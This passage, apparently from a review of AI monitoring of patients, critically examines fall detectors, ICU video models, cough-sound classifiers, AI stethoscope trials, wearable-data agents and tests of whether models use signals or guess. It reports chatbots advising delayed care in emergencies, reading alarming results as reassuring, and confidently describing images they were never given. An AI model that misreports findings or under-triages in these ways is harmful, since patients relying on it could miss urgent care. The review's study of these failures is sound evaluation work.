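In a laboratory test, the system recognised 99.7% of fall images, but the published results did not include specificity. It raised an alert about a hundredth of a second after detecting a fall, so almost all of the delay is the time a nurse takes to arrive. Two of the four triggers detect a patient who is already on the floor, so those alerts can shorten the wait for help but cannot prevent the fall.

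The study compared 3,002 admissions from the two years before the system arrived with 3,002 similar admissions from 2023 and 2024. There were 20 falls in the first group and 17 in the second, or 1.29 and 1.02 per 1,000 patient-days. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, and its uncertainty depends almost entirely on the number of falls:

standard error of log(ratio) = √(1/a + 1/b)

Here a and b are the two fall counts, 20 and 17, which give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.41 to 1.51. The system could therefore have more than halved falls or increased them by half. Adjusting for patients' fall risk changed the estimate from a reduction to an increase (odds ratio 1.48, 0.65 to 3.60). By the same formula, a study would need about 350 falls in the earlier period for an 80% chance of detecting a true one-fifth reduction. Other hospital studies are also small. *Prevention of falls in hospitalized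 patients* (Gervasi, Perego and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a camera system on 362 patients in Italy, and *AI-based patient monitoring for fall prevention in stroke patients* (Danial, Chow and colleagues, 2025) reported a one-year pilot in a single Malaysian stroke unit.

### Emory's fall alerts

Emory Healthcare, a hospital group in Atlanta, uses a sensor meant to detect when a patient is about to get out of bed. It uses LiDAR, which measures distances with pulses of light, instead of a video camera. A purpose-built program recognises movements that often come before getting up. The founder of the manufacturer, VirtuSense, estimates that it detects these movements 30 to 60 seconds before some patients get up. The device then tells the patient that help is coming and alerts staff.

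Emory tried the system in one unit, recorded fewer falls and fewer falls with injury, and extended it to five more hospitals, according to Health Data Management's *Emory expanded AI fall alerts to five hospitals* (2026). The article gives no fall counts. Emory describes the work as a quality-improvement project, and its design cannot separate the effect of the sensor from the effect of the new working routine. Other changes may also have affected the results. Emory Healthcare (2025) describes testing the fall technology at its Midtown hospital together with "virtual nursing", in which remote nurses do tasks such as admission paperwork to give bedside staff more time.

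A before-and-after count can also mislead if managers choose a unit because it has just had an unusually bad run of falls, since falls will probably decrease even if the sensors do nothing. Introducing the sensors to units in random order would help, because the units still waiting for sensors could be compared with those that have them.

### A language model as the fall detector

Junca and Junca (2026), in *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell*, tested Gemini 3.8 Flash on video from thermal cameras, which show warm bodies but no faces. They work for Senecta, which makes the device. A simple program sends the language model a short clip only when it detects sudden sounds or movement. The model's output includes whether the person fell, where they ended up and an explanation of that conclusion.

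It caught 69% of staged laboratory falls by participants whose clips the developers had not used while writing the prompt. It raised no false alarms on 499 clips of other activities, including people lying on the floor. In an occupied bedroom, it caught only four of the nine staged falls that the camera could see. It raised no false alarms there in 76 hours of ordinary life, but with so little recording time, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2 a day.

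Much of the low sensitivity came from one sentence in the prompt, which said that a person who drops out of view has not fallen. Without that sentence, the model caught 83% of the laboratory falls and all nine falls at home, again with no false alarms during ordinary life, but it also mistook deliberate lie-downs for falls. A hospital can therefore change the balance between missed falls and false alarms by editing the prompt, without new training data. But the balance also changes when the supplier updates the model. The previous version, Gemini 3.7 Flash, caught 80% of the same laboratory falls with the same prompt. The newer model also gave different answers to identical requests for 4% of clips.

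Two conventional detectors caught nearly every laboratory fall but raised 14.2 and 23.9 false alarms a day in the bedroom. This comparison favours the language model, because the detectors were trained only on laboratory recordings from a different camera. Adults aged 27 to 37 staged the laboratory falls, and a frail patient sliding off a bed may move differently. *From zero-target transfer to target-site personalization* (2026) adds that public collections of fall videos are often small and staged, and that a detector may report a new fall when someone has already been on the floor for some time.

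### Questions about days of video

In *TRACER*, Durante, Tang and colleagues (2026) went beyond detecting single events such as falls and tried to make an entire intensive care stay searchable. They used two cameras in each of eight rooms at Stanford Hospital. For every minute, a multimodal language model receives 60 frames from each camera, marks which of 15 actions took place and writes a short caption. Every hour, a language model combines these records with the drugs given and writes a report. When a clinician asks a question, another model searches the reports, minute records and clinical record, and can re-examine the original video. The team designed the system to review a stay rather than raise alerts, because intensive care units already have too many alarms.

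The team tested the first step on 397 one-minute clips that people had labelled:

| Model | Accuracy | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84.8% | 61.0% | 78.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 82.3% | 53.3% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, an open model | 79.7% | 34.8% | 79.4% |
| Always giving the commoner answer for each action | 77.7% | 33.6% | 68.9% |

Accuracy looks respectable only because most actions are absent from most clips. The best model missed 39% of the actions that occurred, and the cheaper Flash Lite, which the team used for its larger analysis, missed nearly half. PPV would also be lower in ordinary footage, where Durante and colleagues say all the actions are much rarer than in the clips. Judging from the table, actions were present in about 27% of cases and Flash Lite's specificity was about 93%. If actions were present in 10% of cases, the same error rates would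 give a PPV of about 46%.

Two of the 15 actions matter particularly for safety: sudden torso movements that could indicate agitation, and staff restraining a patient. The clips contained too few examples of either to measure accuracy. The prompt also included an instruction not to infer pain or emotion, so the study cannot show whether such a model can recognise pain in a face.

Errors in the minute records carry over into the hourly reports. The team checked 153 statements in ten reports and found that 84% were fully supported. Three reports stated that the patient had received no drugs in an hour when the record listed some, and each repeated the error in another part. *Logi-PAR* (2026) names such plausible but false descriptions as a major obstacle to using these models for monitoring. The 84% is probably too high, because the team checked statements about movement against the minute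 records instead of the video, so a statement that repeated a mistake in those records would have counted as supported.

For the question-answering step, annotators wrote 144 multiple-choice questions, most with five options, about two patients. Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 76.9% correctly with all the data, 59.6% with only the clinical record, and 39.3% with no patient data, by guessing from the wording. Video therefore helped, but the model correctly answered only 54.5% of questions about events shorter than five minutes. On the eight questions that needed both video and the record, it scored 72.5% both with all the data and with the record alone. This is no evidence that combining them helps, though eight questions are too few to rule it out.

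Finally, the team looked for signs of delirium, a state of sudden confusion that staff often miss when it makes patients quiet rather than restless. Among 280 patients, the 53 with at least one positive delirium test made purposeful movements, such as handling a cup or gesturing, in a median of 5.3% of minutes, compared with 14.6% for the others. This difference is large, and vital signs do not measure purposeful movement. The result does not yet provide a way to detect delirium, because the analysis pooled the whole stay, including days before and after the positive test. Patients with delirium were also deeply sedated somewhat more often, which could explain some of their stillness.

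### Vital signs without contact

Cameras can also measure vital signs. Blood absorbs more green light than the tissue around it, so skin darkens slightly with each heartbeat. A program averages the colour of a patch of skin in each frame and calculates the heart rate from the frequency at which that colour varies. It can measure breathing rate from the rise and fall of the chest. Movement and dim light make the pulse signal harder to recover, as does dark skin, because it reflects less of the light that carries the signal.

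A language model that receives one frame a second cannot measure a pulse from video. A pulse of 112 a minute is 1.87 beats a second, so measuring it would take more than 3.7 frames a second. The change in skin colour with each heartbeat is also so small that an image encoder is unlikely to preserve it. A better design would run a specialist program on the video and pass the result to the language model as text, as ECG systems do with measured intervals.

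### Coughs and lung sounds

In a spectrogram, a cough appears as a short burst covering almost every pitch. A heartbeat is two brief, low-pitched marks, and a murmur partly fills the gap between them. *RespiraMFM* (Siam, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used windows of 64 milliseconds instead of the usual 25. Longer windows suit the steady tone of a wheeze better than they suit a crackle.

Their system combines a cough or stethoscope recording with a text description of the patient's symptoms and history. The team trained a projection network to place each sound's vector close to the vector for the same patient's text and far from those of other patients. A language model with 2.7 billion weights receives both and outputs a probability of disease. The team trained it on four collections of recordings and tested it on three others:

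| Disease | Test examples | In the training data? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 1,747 | Yes | 0.908 |
| Tuberculosis | 2,053 | Yes | 0.689 |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) | 132 | Yes | 0.829 |
| Pneumonia | 120 | No | 0.709 |
| Asthma | 201 | No | 0.552 |

The system beat three earlier models in every row, although its asthma result is close to guessing and the last three test sets are small. Most of the performance came from the text. On the COVID-19 recordings, the system classified 61.0% of people correctly from sound alone, 79.3% from text alone and 82.0% from both. Sound helped most among infected people with mild or no symptoms, where it might matter most, but the combined system still detected only 40% of them.

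There is reason to doubt even the gain from sound. *Correspondence Is Not Transfer* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined the British COVID-19 collection that Siam and colleagues used for training. Researchers had recruited infected and uninfected people through different channels, and the channel alone predicted infection with an AUROC of 0.997. A model could therefore score well by detecting differences between the groups that are unrelated to the virus. When He and colleagues compared infected and uninfected people with similar measured characteristics, three sound encoders scored only 0.54 to 0.58.

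The study also tested the training step that matches sound to text. If this step teaches a model about disease, pairing each cough with its own patient's text should work better than pairing it with the text of another patient of the same sex and disease status. Correct pairing made it easier to find the right patient's description from a cough, but it made no consistent difference to predicting disease in 12 comparisons across four collections, and every confidence interval included zero. A small benefit is still possible because the study tested only the matching step, not the full language model, and three of its four matched test sets had just 200 people.

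Lung recordings have a similar problem. Siam and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.999 for COPD on part of a widely used stethoscope collection that they also used for training. *Metadata-Conditioned Audio Transformers for Adaptive Respiratory Sound Classification* (2026) reports that this collection covers 126 patients and four recording devices, and that 122 of the patients were recorded with only one device each. A model can then learn the sound of the device instead of the disease. The AUROC fell to 0.829 on recordings from another source, which fits that explanation, though differences between the patients could also account for it. *Resp-Agent* (2026) introduces a larger collection that reserves whole sources for testing, which makes such shortcuts easier to detect.

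### Trials of AI stethoscopes

An AI stethoscope records heart sounds and a short ECG together, and purpose-built classifiers give a yes-or-no answer for each condition. *Automated Detection of Reduced Ejection Fraction Using an ECG-Enabled Digital Stethoscope* reports 77.5% sensitivity and 78.3% specificity for detecting a heart that pumps out 40% or less of its blood with each beat. *Artificial intelligence in early heart failure detection*, a review that probably describes the same study, adds that 98% of negative results were correct. These figures imply that about 7% of patients had the condition and that only about one in five positive results was correct.

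The largest trial, *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 205 British general practices to receive the stethoscopes or to continue as usual. Practices given the stethoscopes did not have a higher rate of new heart failure diagnoses than the others (rate ratio 0.94, 95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02).

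Low use could explain this. The trial's protocol let doctors decide when to use the device. They recorded 12,725 examinations in practices with 701,933 registered patients, so at most 1.8% of patients were examined with it. Kelshiker and colleagues also found that use of the stethoscope was associated with more diagnoses, and Imperial BRC's *AI-enabled stethoscopes help diagnose heart conditions in GP surgeries* presents the device as finding heart conditions faster and more often. But this association is much weaker evidence than the randomised comparison, because doctors probably used the device on patients they already suspected of having heart disease.

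A smaller trial in Nigeria had a better result. It compared screening with an AI stethoscope and ECG to usual care for detecting heart failure related to pregnancy. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* reports that, among 1,232 participants, a weakened heart was detected in 4.1% of the screened group and 2.0% of the other. If the groups were equal in size, that is about 25 women compared with 12. Several of the trial's researchers declared financial interests in the technology. The contrast with the British trial suggests that these devices find more disease when staff screen a defined group than when each doctor decides whether to use them.

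### Vital signs, video, sound and text together

None of these systems combines all four modalities:

| System | Vital signs | Video | Sound | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Durante and colleagues | Yes, from the record | Yes | No | Structured records, without doctors' notes |
| Junca and Junca | No | Thermal | Yes, at home | No |
| Siam and colleagues | No | No | Coughs and lungs | Symptoms and history |
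| AI stethoscopes | ECG | No | Heart | No |

*Multimodal artificial intelligence in medicine* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research published from January 2020 to August 2025 and found that relatively few studies used three or more modalities. Those that did mostly combined scans, tissue samples, genetic data and text rather than bedside recordings. There are therefore few measurements of what vital signs, video, sound and text each add to the other three at the bedside. A useful study would start with a strong model that uses vital signs and notes, then add video and sound one at a time.

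### How privacy shapes the design

Measures that protect patients' privacy also limit what a system can detect. On the Korean ward, patients give written consent on admission. AI-PAM blurs its video, blurs it further when staff close the curtains for a procedure, and deletes recordings after a day. The hospital puts no cameras in bathrooms and disables sound recording. The system can still detect a fall in blurred video, but blurring probably removes the facial detail needed to recognise pain. Without sound, the system cannot detect a cough or slurred speech.

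Another approach is to send less data out of the room. Nobi sells a ceiling light for nursing homes that detects falls, sends data to the cloud only after a fall and deletes them after 14 days, according to Healthcare Brew (2026). In *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection*, a depth camera monitored patients with Parkinson's disease and similar conditions for 6,272 hours, and the system processed the images locally. Lower resolution also helps protect privacy, but it can make falls harder to detect. Gemini caught 69% of laboratory falls from thermal images of 32 by 24 pixels, but only 34% at 8 by 6. Protecting only the picture is not enough, because a voice can identify a person as well as a face can, and Senecta's prototype archived continuous sound from the bedroom.

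Running the language model itself on site currently lowers accuracy. Stanford's agreement on patient data allowed only one family of commercial models, and the open models that a hospital could run on its own computers missed at least 65% of the actions in the video clips. These open models were small, so a hospital with computers powerful enough to run larger ones might get better results.

Consent is harder to obtain for continuous recording than for a blood test, because a camera in a shared room also films roommates, visitors and nurses who have not agreed to be recorded. Some of the patients who might benefit most, such as those with delirium, may be unable to consent when recording starts. Durante and colleagues list consent, staff surveillance and fairness as questions that hospitals must settle before using such a system.

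## What can models do with data from watches and home sensors?

Consent is simpler for sensors at home than for cameras on a ward, because people usually buy the sensor themselves and can take it off when they like, but the data are harder to interpret.

### How home data differ from ward data

A bedside monitor records a patient in bed for a few days, and hospital records show whether that patient died or moved to intensive care. A watch records someone walking, sleeping and cooking, often for years. Most of the figures it displays are estimates from the manufacturer's algorithms rather than direct measurements, as *Consumer Smartwatch Technology in Health and Performance Research* explains. Readings can also be missing even when the watch is worn. In *Validation and Feasibility of a Consumer-Grade Wearable Sleep Monitoring Device*, five nurses wore an Apple Watch for a total of 67 nights,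 and it produced a valid sleep recording on 56 of them.

Switching devices can look like a change in health. A journalist with ten years of Apple Watch data found big swings in resting heart rate with each new watch, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (2026).

Training a classifier requires confirmed outcomes, which home data rarely include. *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026), which describes a model built on Fitbit and Pixel Watch data, lists the difficulty of collecting reliable outcome labels among its limitations. It also notes that owners of these watches may not represent the wider population. Because no clinician is monitoring the data, an alert may reach only the wearer, who has to decide what to do.

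### Judging change against the person's own past

Months of data do allow a comparison that NEWS2 cannot make. A resting pulse of 90 scores no points on NEWS2, whether the patient's pulse is always 90 or was 62 last month. Krieger (2026), in *From continuous signals to accountable care*, proposes that monitoring of older adults should start from each person's own baseline and judge a change by four properties:

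- size, meaning how far the reading has moved from the person's usual level;
- persistence, meaning how long the change lasts or how often it returns;
- agreement, meaning whether other relevant signals change at the same time and in a direction that fits;
- signal quality, meaning whether the readings are complete and technically reliable.

Krieger's main example is heart failure, in which a weakened heart lets fluid build up in the body and lungs. A slightly higher heart rate alone means little, since poor sleep or a warm room can cause it. If the person is also less active, gaining weight, newly breathless and has lower blood oxygen at night, the most likely explanation is that the heart failure is getting worse.

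Krieger gives no thresholds, so the numbers below are invented. They use a rule from *AskWearables* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026), which describes software that sits between a person's watch data and a language model. The rule takes the last 28 valid days from the same device and treats the middle half of the readings as the usual range. It then divides a new reading's distance outside that range by the range's width. For example, a pulse of 73 is 5 beats above a usual range of 64–68, which is 4 beats wide, so the result is 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25.

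| Signal | Usual range | This week | Distance outside range | NEWS2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resting pulse | 64–68 | 73 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Steps a day | 4,500–5,500 | 2,500 | 2.0 | Not measured |
| Weight | 70.0–70.6 kg | 72.2 kg | 2.7 | Not measured |
| Night-time oxygen saturation | 95–96% | 94% | 1.0 | 1 |
| Breathlessness on the stairs | None | New | – | Not measured |

If the other NEWS2 readings were normal, this person would score 1.

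Requiring several signals to agree reduces false alerts. By definition, a healthy person's pulse is above the usual range on about a quarter of days, so an alert based on pulse alone would sound about 90 times a year. If the four measured signals varied independently, all four would be on the worrying side on only 0.25⁴ = 0.4% of ordinary days, or one or two days a year. In practice, this will happen more often, because a cold or a week of bad weather can shift several signals at once. Requiring the change to last several days would remove some of the remaining false alerts.

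When several signals agree, they narrow down the cause but don't settle it. Krieger's pattern for an infection, like the one for heart failure, includes a higher heart rate and less activity, sometimes with lower oxygen, but temperature rises instead of weight. Krieger therefore proposes that a nurse check symptoms, blood pressure and weight before anyone changes a drug. Krieger also wants every system to have rules, set in advance, for who receives an alert, how quickly they review it, what would confirm it and what happens next.

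Krieger states that nobody has yet tested the framework on patients. A baseline that moves with the person can also miss slow changes. If someone's resting pulse rises by one beat per minute each month, a 28-day baseline rises with it, so the difference between them stays small. The baseline in *AskWearables* restarts with each new device and needs at least 14 valid days, so someone who changes watches has no baseline for at least two weeks.

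### Getting the arithmetic right

A language model has to calculate a change correctly before it can judge it. *WearableQA* (Lee, Chen et al., 2026) tested this on the records of 200 real users. Each record had up to 500 days of 16 daily measures, such as steps, sleep and resting heart rate, plus blood tests. A program calculated the answers to 4,084 questions with ten options each, so guessing would score 10%. The 14 models scored between 19.6% and 72.9%, and most scored below 60%. They generally did badly on questions that required calculating an answer from the raw measurements, such as finding a trend.

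Kodathala and colleagues compared two ways of supplying the data. In one, the model received a person's entire 45-day record in the prompt. In the other, it sent a question to their software, where a second language model chose a calculation, tested code carried it out, and the first model received a short result with warnings about missing days. The ten people were simulated, so the true answers were known, and their data contained typical faults. These are the results on 100 questions:

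| Model | Whole record in the prompt | Code does the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98% | 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 82% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92% | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 98% |

The strongest models needed little help with these questions. Gemini's low score came mostly from runs that reached the output limit before giving an answer. Weaker models made errors that would matter clinically. When one person's phone and watch had both counted the same walks, gpt-oss-120b added the two counts and got 11,405 steps instead of 7,409. Llama reported a total for a week with three missing days as if the week were complete, even after the software had warned that the true total was unknown.

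Kodathala and colleagues were testing their own software on questions that suited it. On questions from an older benchmark, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65% with the whole record and 45% with the software, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 67% and 52%. The researchers traced part of the drop to their rules on which results the software could release. After they changed the rules, six open models scored 55% with either method on new questions from that benchmark.

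### The personal health agent

Heydari, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *The anatomy of a personal health agent*, built a system that goes on to explain the data and give advice. It divides the work among three agents, each of which is a language model with its own instructions and tools:

- The data science agent turns a vague question such as "am I getting more fit?" into a written analysis plan, then writes and runs code to carry it out.
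- The domain expert agent searches medical sources and relates the results to blood tests and health conditions.
- The health coach agent asks about goals and obstacles before it suggests a change.

A fourth component, the orchestrator, chooses a main agent for each question and calls on the others as needed. For a question about improving sleep, the coach is the main agent, and the data science agent first analyses last week's sleep data. The main agent then checks the draft answer, and the system stores goals and findings for later turns.

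The data came from a study of 1,165 people who wore a Fitbit or Pixel Watch, had a blood test and filled in questionnaires. The system received the watch data as tables, the questionnaire answers as text and the laboratory results as PDF documents. Most tests compared the system with its underlying language model, Gemini 2.0, without the agents.

| Task | Who or what scored it | Baseline | Agent |
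|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of analysis plans | A language model checked against ten data scientists | 53.7% | 75.6% |
| Code that passes tests on the first attempt | 173 automatic tests | 58.4% | 75.5% |
| Medical and coaching exam questions | Answer key | 81.8% | 83.6% |
| Health summaries rated useful or very useful | Five clinicians | 30% | 65% |
| Overall quality of conversations | Three health experts | 54.4% | 72.8% |

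In the last row, the baseline is an earlier single-agent system. A version in which the three agents answered separately scored 64.3%, so part of the gain comes from coordination.

The largest improvement was in checking whether there was enough data for the planned analysis, where the score rose from 5.3% to 66.5%. This check matters a great deal for watch data. Judging by the exam questions, the agents added little medical knowledge. Gemini 2.0 is several generations old, and newer models may need less support. However, Heydari and colleagues report that the data science and expert agents also improved models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

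Users were less convinced than experts. Of 45 people who talked to all three systems, 21 preferred the full agent overall, 13 the separate agents and 11 the single agent. If everyone had chosen at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time. The users discussed health data matched to their condition rather than their own data. The full agent took an average of 205 seconds to reply, compared with 36 for the single agent.

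### A good summary is not a correct prediction

The clinicians judged whether the summaries were complete, relevant and well sourced, and rated about one in six as potentially harmful, usually mildly. They could not judge whether the summaries were right about participants' future health, because the study did not track who later fell ill. In the closest test to prediction, the expert agent had to name a diagnosis from symptoms that 2,000 people had described in their own words. Its first choice matched the diagnosis they later reported in 46.1% of cases, about five percentage points more than an earlier system, but the test used no watch data. Heydari and colleagues state that their results do not show lasting changes in behaviour or better health.

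In *Toward Personalized Sleep Guidance from Wearable Data Using Language Models*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write sleep advice from 14 to 60 days of Fitbit records. The model is small enough to run on a personal device. Medical students rated its advice 4.99 out of 5 for safety and 4.06 for overall quality. The records came from people who never received the advice, so nobody knows whether following it would have improved their sleep.

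Yu and Masum (2026), in *HybridSense-LLM*, tested how well a language model predicts wellness scores from watch data. Their system reduces each period of data to summary statistics such as the mean, the spread and the skewness (how lopsided the values are). A random forest, trained separately for each wellness score, selects the most informative statistics, and the system writes them into a prompt as a small table. One version adds short stretches of the original readings. The language model then returns a single number for stress, fatigue, sleep quality or readiness to exercise, which the researchers compare with the person's own rating.

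Adding the original readings improved only the readiness predictions. Prompts without examples worked best for stress and fatigue, but examples helped with sleep quality. These differences are weak evidence because the 1,836 daily records came from only 16 people. The study also tried three language models, seven prompt styles and two kinds of input, and with 42 combinations for each rating, some will do well by chance.

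People's own mood ratings were among the strongest inputs for all four targets. A model that estimates stress from reported mood is partly predicting one questionnaire answer from another. A fairer test of the watch would compare the predictions with and without the mood ratings.

### Models that put sensor data into words

A sensor-language model learns to connect the signal itself with text, usually through an encoder, instead of relying on statistics written into a prompt. SensorLM does this for data from wearable devices. According to a comparison in *PPG-LM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), SensorLM works on a day of processed readings rather than the raw waveform, and its training text describes those same readings. Such text can teach a model to describe a restless night, but it contains nothing about who later became ill.

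PPG-LM adds that kind of information from health records. Wang and colleagues trained it on about 73,700 hours of PPG, the light-based pulse signal that many watches also record. They paired the signal with text at three scales. For each 30-second window, a program measured and described features such as pulse rate, rhythm and signal quality. Other captions named a drug that staff gave around that time, or summarised the whole visit, including the patient's age, complaint and past diagnoses.

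The model then had to name features of a signal, estimate vital signs, and pick the right description of a recording from 100 candidates. It picked the right description 97.5% of the time for emergency patients from the hospital that supplied its training data, and 55.5% of the time for surgical patients in Seoul. GPT-6 Sol scored 24% and 20% on the same two groups, but it had not trained on captions written from the same templates.

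PPG-LM's estimates of systolic blood pressure were off by an average of 12.5 mmHg, compared with about 20 for the general models. An error of 12.5 mmHg is still wider than a NEWS2 band such as 101–110. PPG-LM's average heart rate error was 3.9 beats a minute, only slightly better than GPT-6 Sol's 4.6. At detecting a patient's regular medication or an existing illness from the pulse signal, it scored 52% to 57% on a measure where guessing scores 50%.

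These results don't show that PPG-LM would work on a watch, because all its recordings came from hospital monitors in an emergency department, in intensive care and during surgery. A watch on a moving wrist produces a much noisier signal. Wang and colleagues also compared its predictions of events such as death in hospital with those of other signal models, not with those of a model that used routine records.

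### Do consumer assistants give the same answer twice?

ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched on 7 January 2026, lets people connect fitness apps, watches and medical records to the chatbot (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub*). A journalist gave it ten years of watch data, with 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements, and asked for a heart health grade. It gave an F, then a D after the journalist added medical records. When the journalist repeated the question, the grade varied between F and B. Claude's grades varied between C and B−.

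The journalist's doctor disagreed with the F and considered the risk of a heart attack very low. ChatGPT had relied heavily on the watch's estimate of VO2 max, the most oxygen the body can use during exercise. Independent researchers have found that this estimate is 13% too low on average. ChatGPT had also treated the jumps between watches as real changes, and it sometimes failed to retain the journalist's age and sex. OpenAI could not reproduce the swings.

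This is one person's experience with products that have since changed, and a letter grade for heart health has no agreed definition. Kodathala and colleagues tested consistency in a more controlled way, asking six open models 20 questions about sleep five times each. The models gave the same answer all five times for 49% of the questions when the whole record was in the prompt, and for 86% when code did the calculation. The test did not include the strongest commercial models.

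Opinions of the newest products are also mixed. In *I like Google Health's biggest features of 2026*, Boxall (2026) values the features but found over several weeks that they could do more harm than good and were sometimes useless in a conversation with a professional. This is a reviewer's judgement, not the result of a controlled test.

### Missed emergencies

Some people who use an assistant that reads watch data will eventually need emergency care. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, gave ChatGPT Health 60 written cases in 16 variations each and asked it to choose one of four levels of urgency. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

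Those 64 responses cover only two conditions, so 52% is not a general error rate. ChatGPT Health gave the wrong advice in 28 of the 32 responses about a severe asthma attack and in 5 of the 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In an additional test with four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, it made no such errors in 128 responses.

The cases contained no watch data, but half of them included measurements such as oxygen saturation or blood results. These measurements made the advice more accurate overall, mainly by preventing unnecessary visits to the doctor, but errors remained in emergencies. For ketoacidosis, every response was correct when the case described only symptoms, but five of 16 were wrong when it included blood results. The explanations described some of those results as reassuring. A normal pulse reading from a watch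 could have the same effect.

Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that the way both conditions progress makes them emergencies, and that a single description captures this progression poorly. Readings from the previous hours or days might help, but a test would have to give them to the model.

Newer chatbots seem to do better on breathing problems. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that was not urgent enough in four of 50 responses to high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in eight and Grok 4.1 in 11. This study's cases and scoring differ from those of Ramaswamy and colleagues, so comparing the results does not show how much the products have improved.

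## Does the model read the signal or guess from the text?

A model can name the right diagnosis without using the signal. Siam and colleagues tested a cough system that classified more people correctly from their written symptoms than from their recordings. They could see this only because they tested each input separately. Most studies give a model the signal and the text together and count correct answers, so they cannot show which input the answers came from.

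A hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that its input does not support, such as a QRS complex of 148 milliseconds when the trace shows 95. A stated finding is grounded if it depends on what the signal shows. A true statement can still be ungrounded. A model that calls every heart rhythm normal will be right about most patients, but it would give the same answer for another patient's ECG. Researchers therefore test grounding by changing the signal and checking whether the output changes to match.

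*MIRAGE* (2026) uses the word "mirage" for an extreme case, in which a model describes an image it was never given. Most of the models it tested confidently answered questions about missing images 90% to 100% of the time.

### Where else an answer can come from

The wording of a question can reveal the answer. "Which leads show the ST elevation?" implies that there is some. (ST elevation is a raised stretch of the trace just after the QRS complex, and a classic sign of a heart attack.) The notes can also suggest the answer, since crushing chest pain in a 60-year-old smoker makes a heart attack likely even before an ECG. Doctors rightly use such context, but they order the ECG to get independent evidence. If a model reports an ECG finding that it inferred from the notes, the doctor counts the same evidence twice.

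A model can also score well by giving common answers. *ECG-LLM* reports 76.7% accuracy on yes/no questions about PTB-XL, a public ECG collection, where always giving the more common answer would score 67.7%. The same model was 94.8% accurate at detecting fluid build-up around the heart, but only 1.3% of the patients had it, so always answering "no" would have scored 98.7%. Only 6% of the model's positive answers were right.

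In multiple-choice tests, the wording of the options also helps models guess the answer. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote medical image questions without changing the medical content or the correct answer. Accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points when they evened out the length of the options, by 3.5 when they removed absolute or conspicuous wording, and by 4.8 when they removed words about position.

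### Taking the signal away

Pham, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PulseLM*, measured how well a model performs with part of the input missing. They paired more than a million 10-second PPG recordings from 16 public datasets with nearly 2.5 million questions, such as whether the heart rate is normal, and trained models on different inputs. The ranges below cover two PPG encoders and, in the last row, four language models.

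| Model | Input | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "Blind" | Question only | 56.7% |
| "Deaf" | Signal only | 42.6–45.5% |
| Simple fusion, no large language model | Both | 60.2–63.9% |
| Large language model with a PPG encoder | Both | 66.4–72.8% |

The model given the signal without the question scores low, but this does not mean that the signal is uninformative, because the model cannot tell whether it should output a heart rate category or a stress level.

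The signal probably contributes less than the 16-point gap between the blind model and the best language model. With one of the two encoders, all four language models have identical scores, to one decimal place, on nine of the 16 datasets. On three of those nine, the blind model also has the same score. The most likely explanation is that the language models gave the most common answer to each kind of question, whatever the signal was. If so, giving the most common answer scores 69.7% on average across these nine datasets, compared with 58.9% for the blind model and 72.1% for the best language model, which used the other encoder. The signal would then have added about two points on these datasets, rather than the 13-point gap with the blind model. A fairer control would be the same language model trained on the questions without the signal.

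*ECG-LLM* describes two checks of this kind. When the researchers supplied no ECG, the model's output was a request for the trace instead of a diagnosis. When they supplied random noise, its answers stopped making clinical sense. The paper gives no counts for either result, and noise is an easy test because it doesn't resemble a real ECG. These checks show that the model's answers depend on its input, but a model could pass both and still use the wrong features of a real trace.

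The developers also tried to discourage guessing during training. For the first 1,500 updates, they trained only the projection network between the ECG encoder and the language model, because the language model might otherwise have learned to answer from the question alone before the ECG vectors were usable.

### Removing and swapping images

General-purpose models usually receive an ECG as a picture, so tests with other medical images are relevant. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, removed the images from multiple-choice questions based on two medical journals. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the *New England Journal of Medicine* questions, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the *JAMA* questions.

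The researchers then picked 175 questions that clinicians agreed required the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the image and 37.7% without it, compared with 20% for random guessing. When the researchers replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, its accuracy without the image dropped to 20%. GPT-5 had apparently been using relationships among the original options. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without the image because it usually refused to answer, which is the better response in a hospital.

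In another test, Gu and colleagues replaced the image in 40 questions with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They interpret the drop as a sign that models rely on learned pairings of images and answers. However, a model that ignored the image would have kept its old answer and scored close to zero, so GPT-5 must have followed the new image in about half of the questions. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the new images may also have been harder to interpret.

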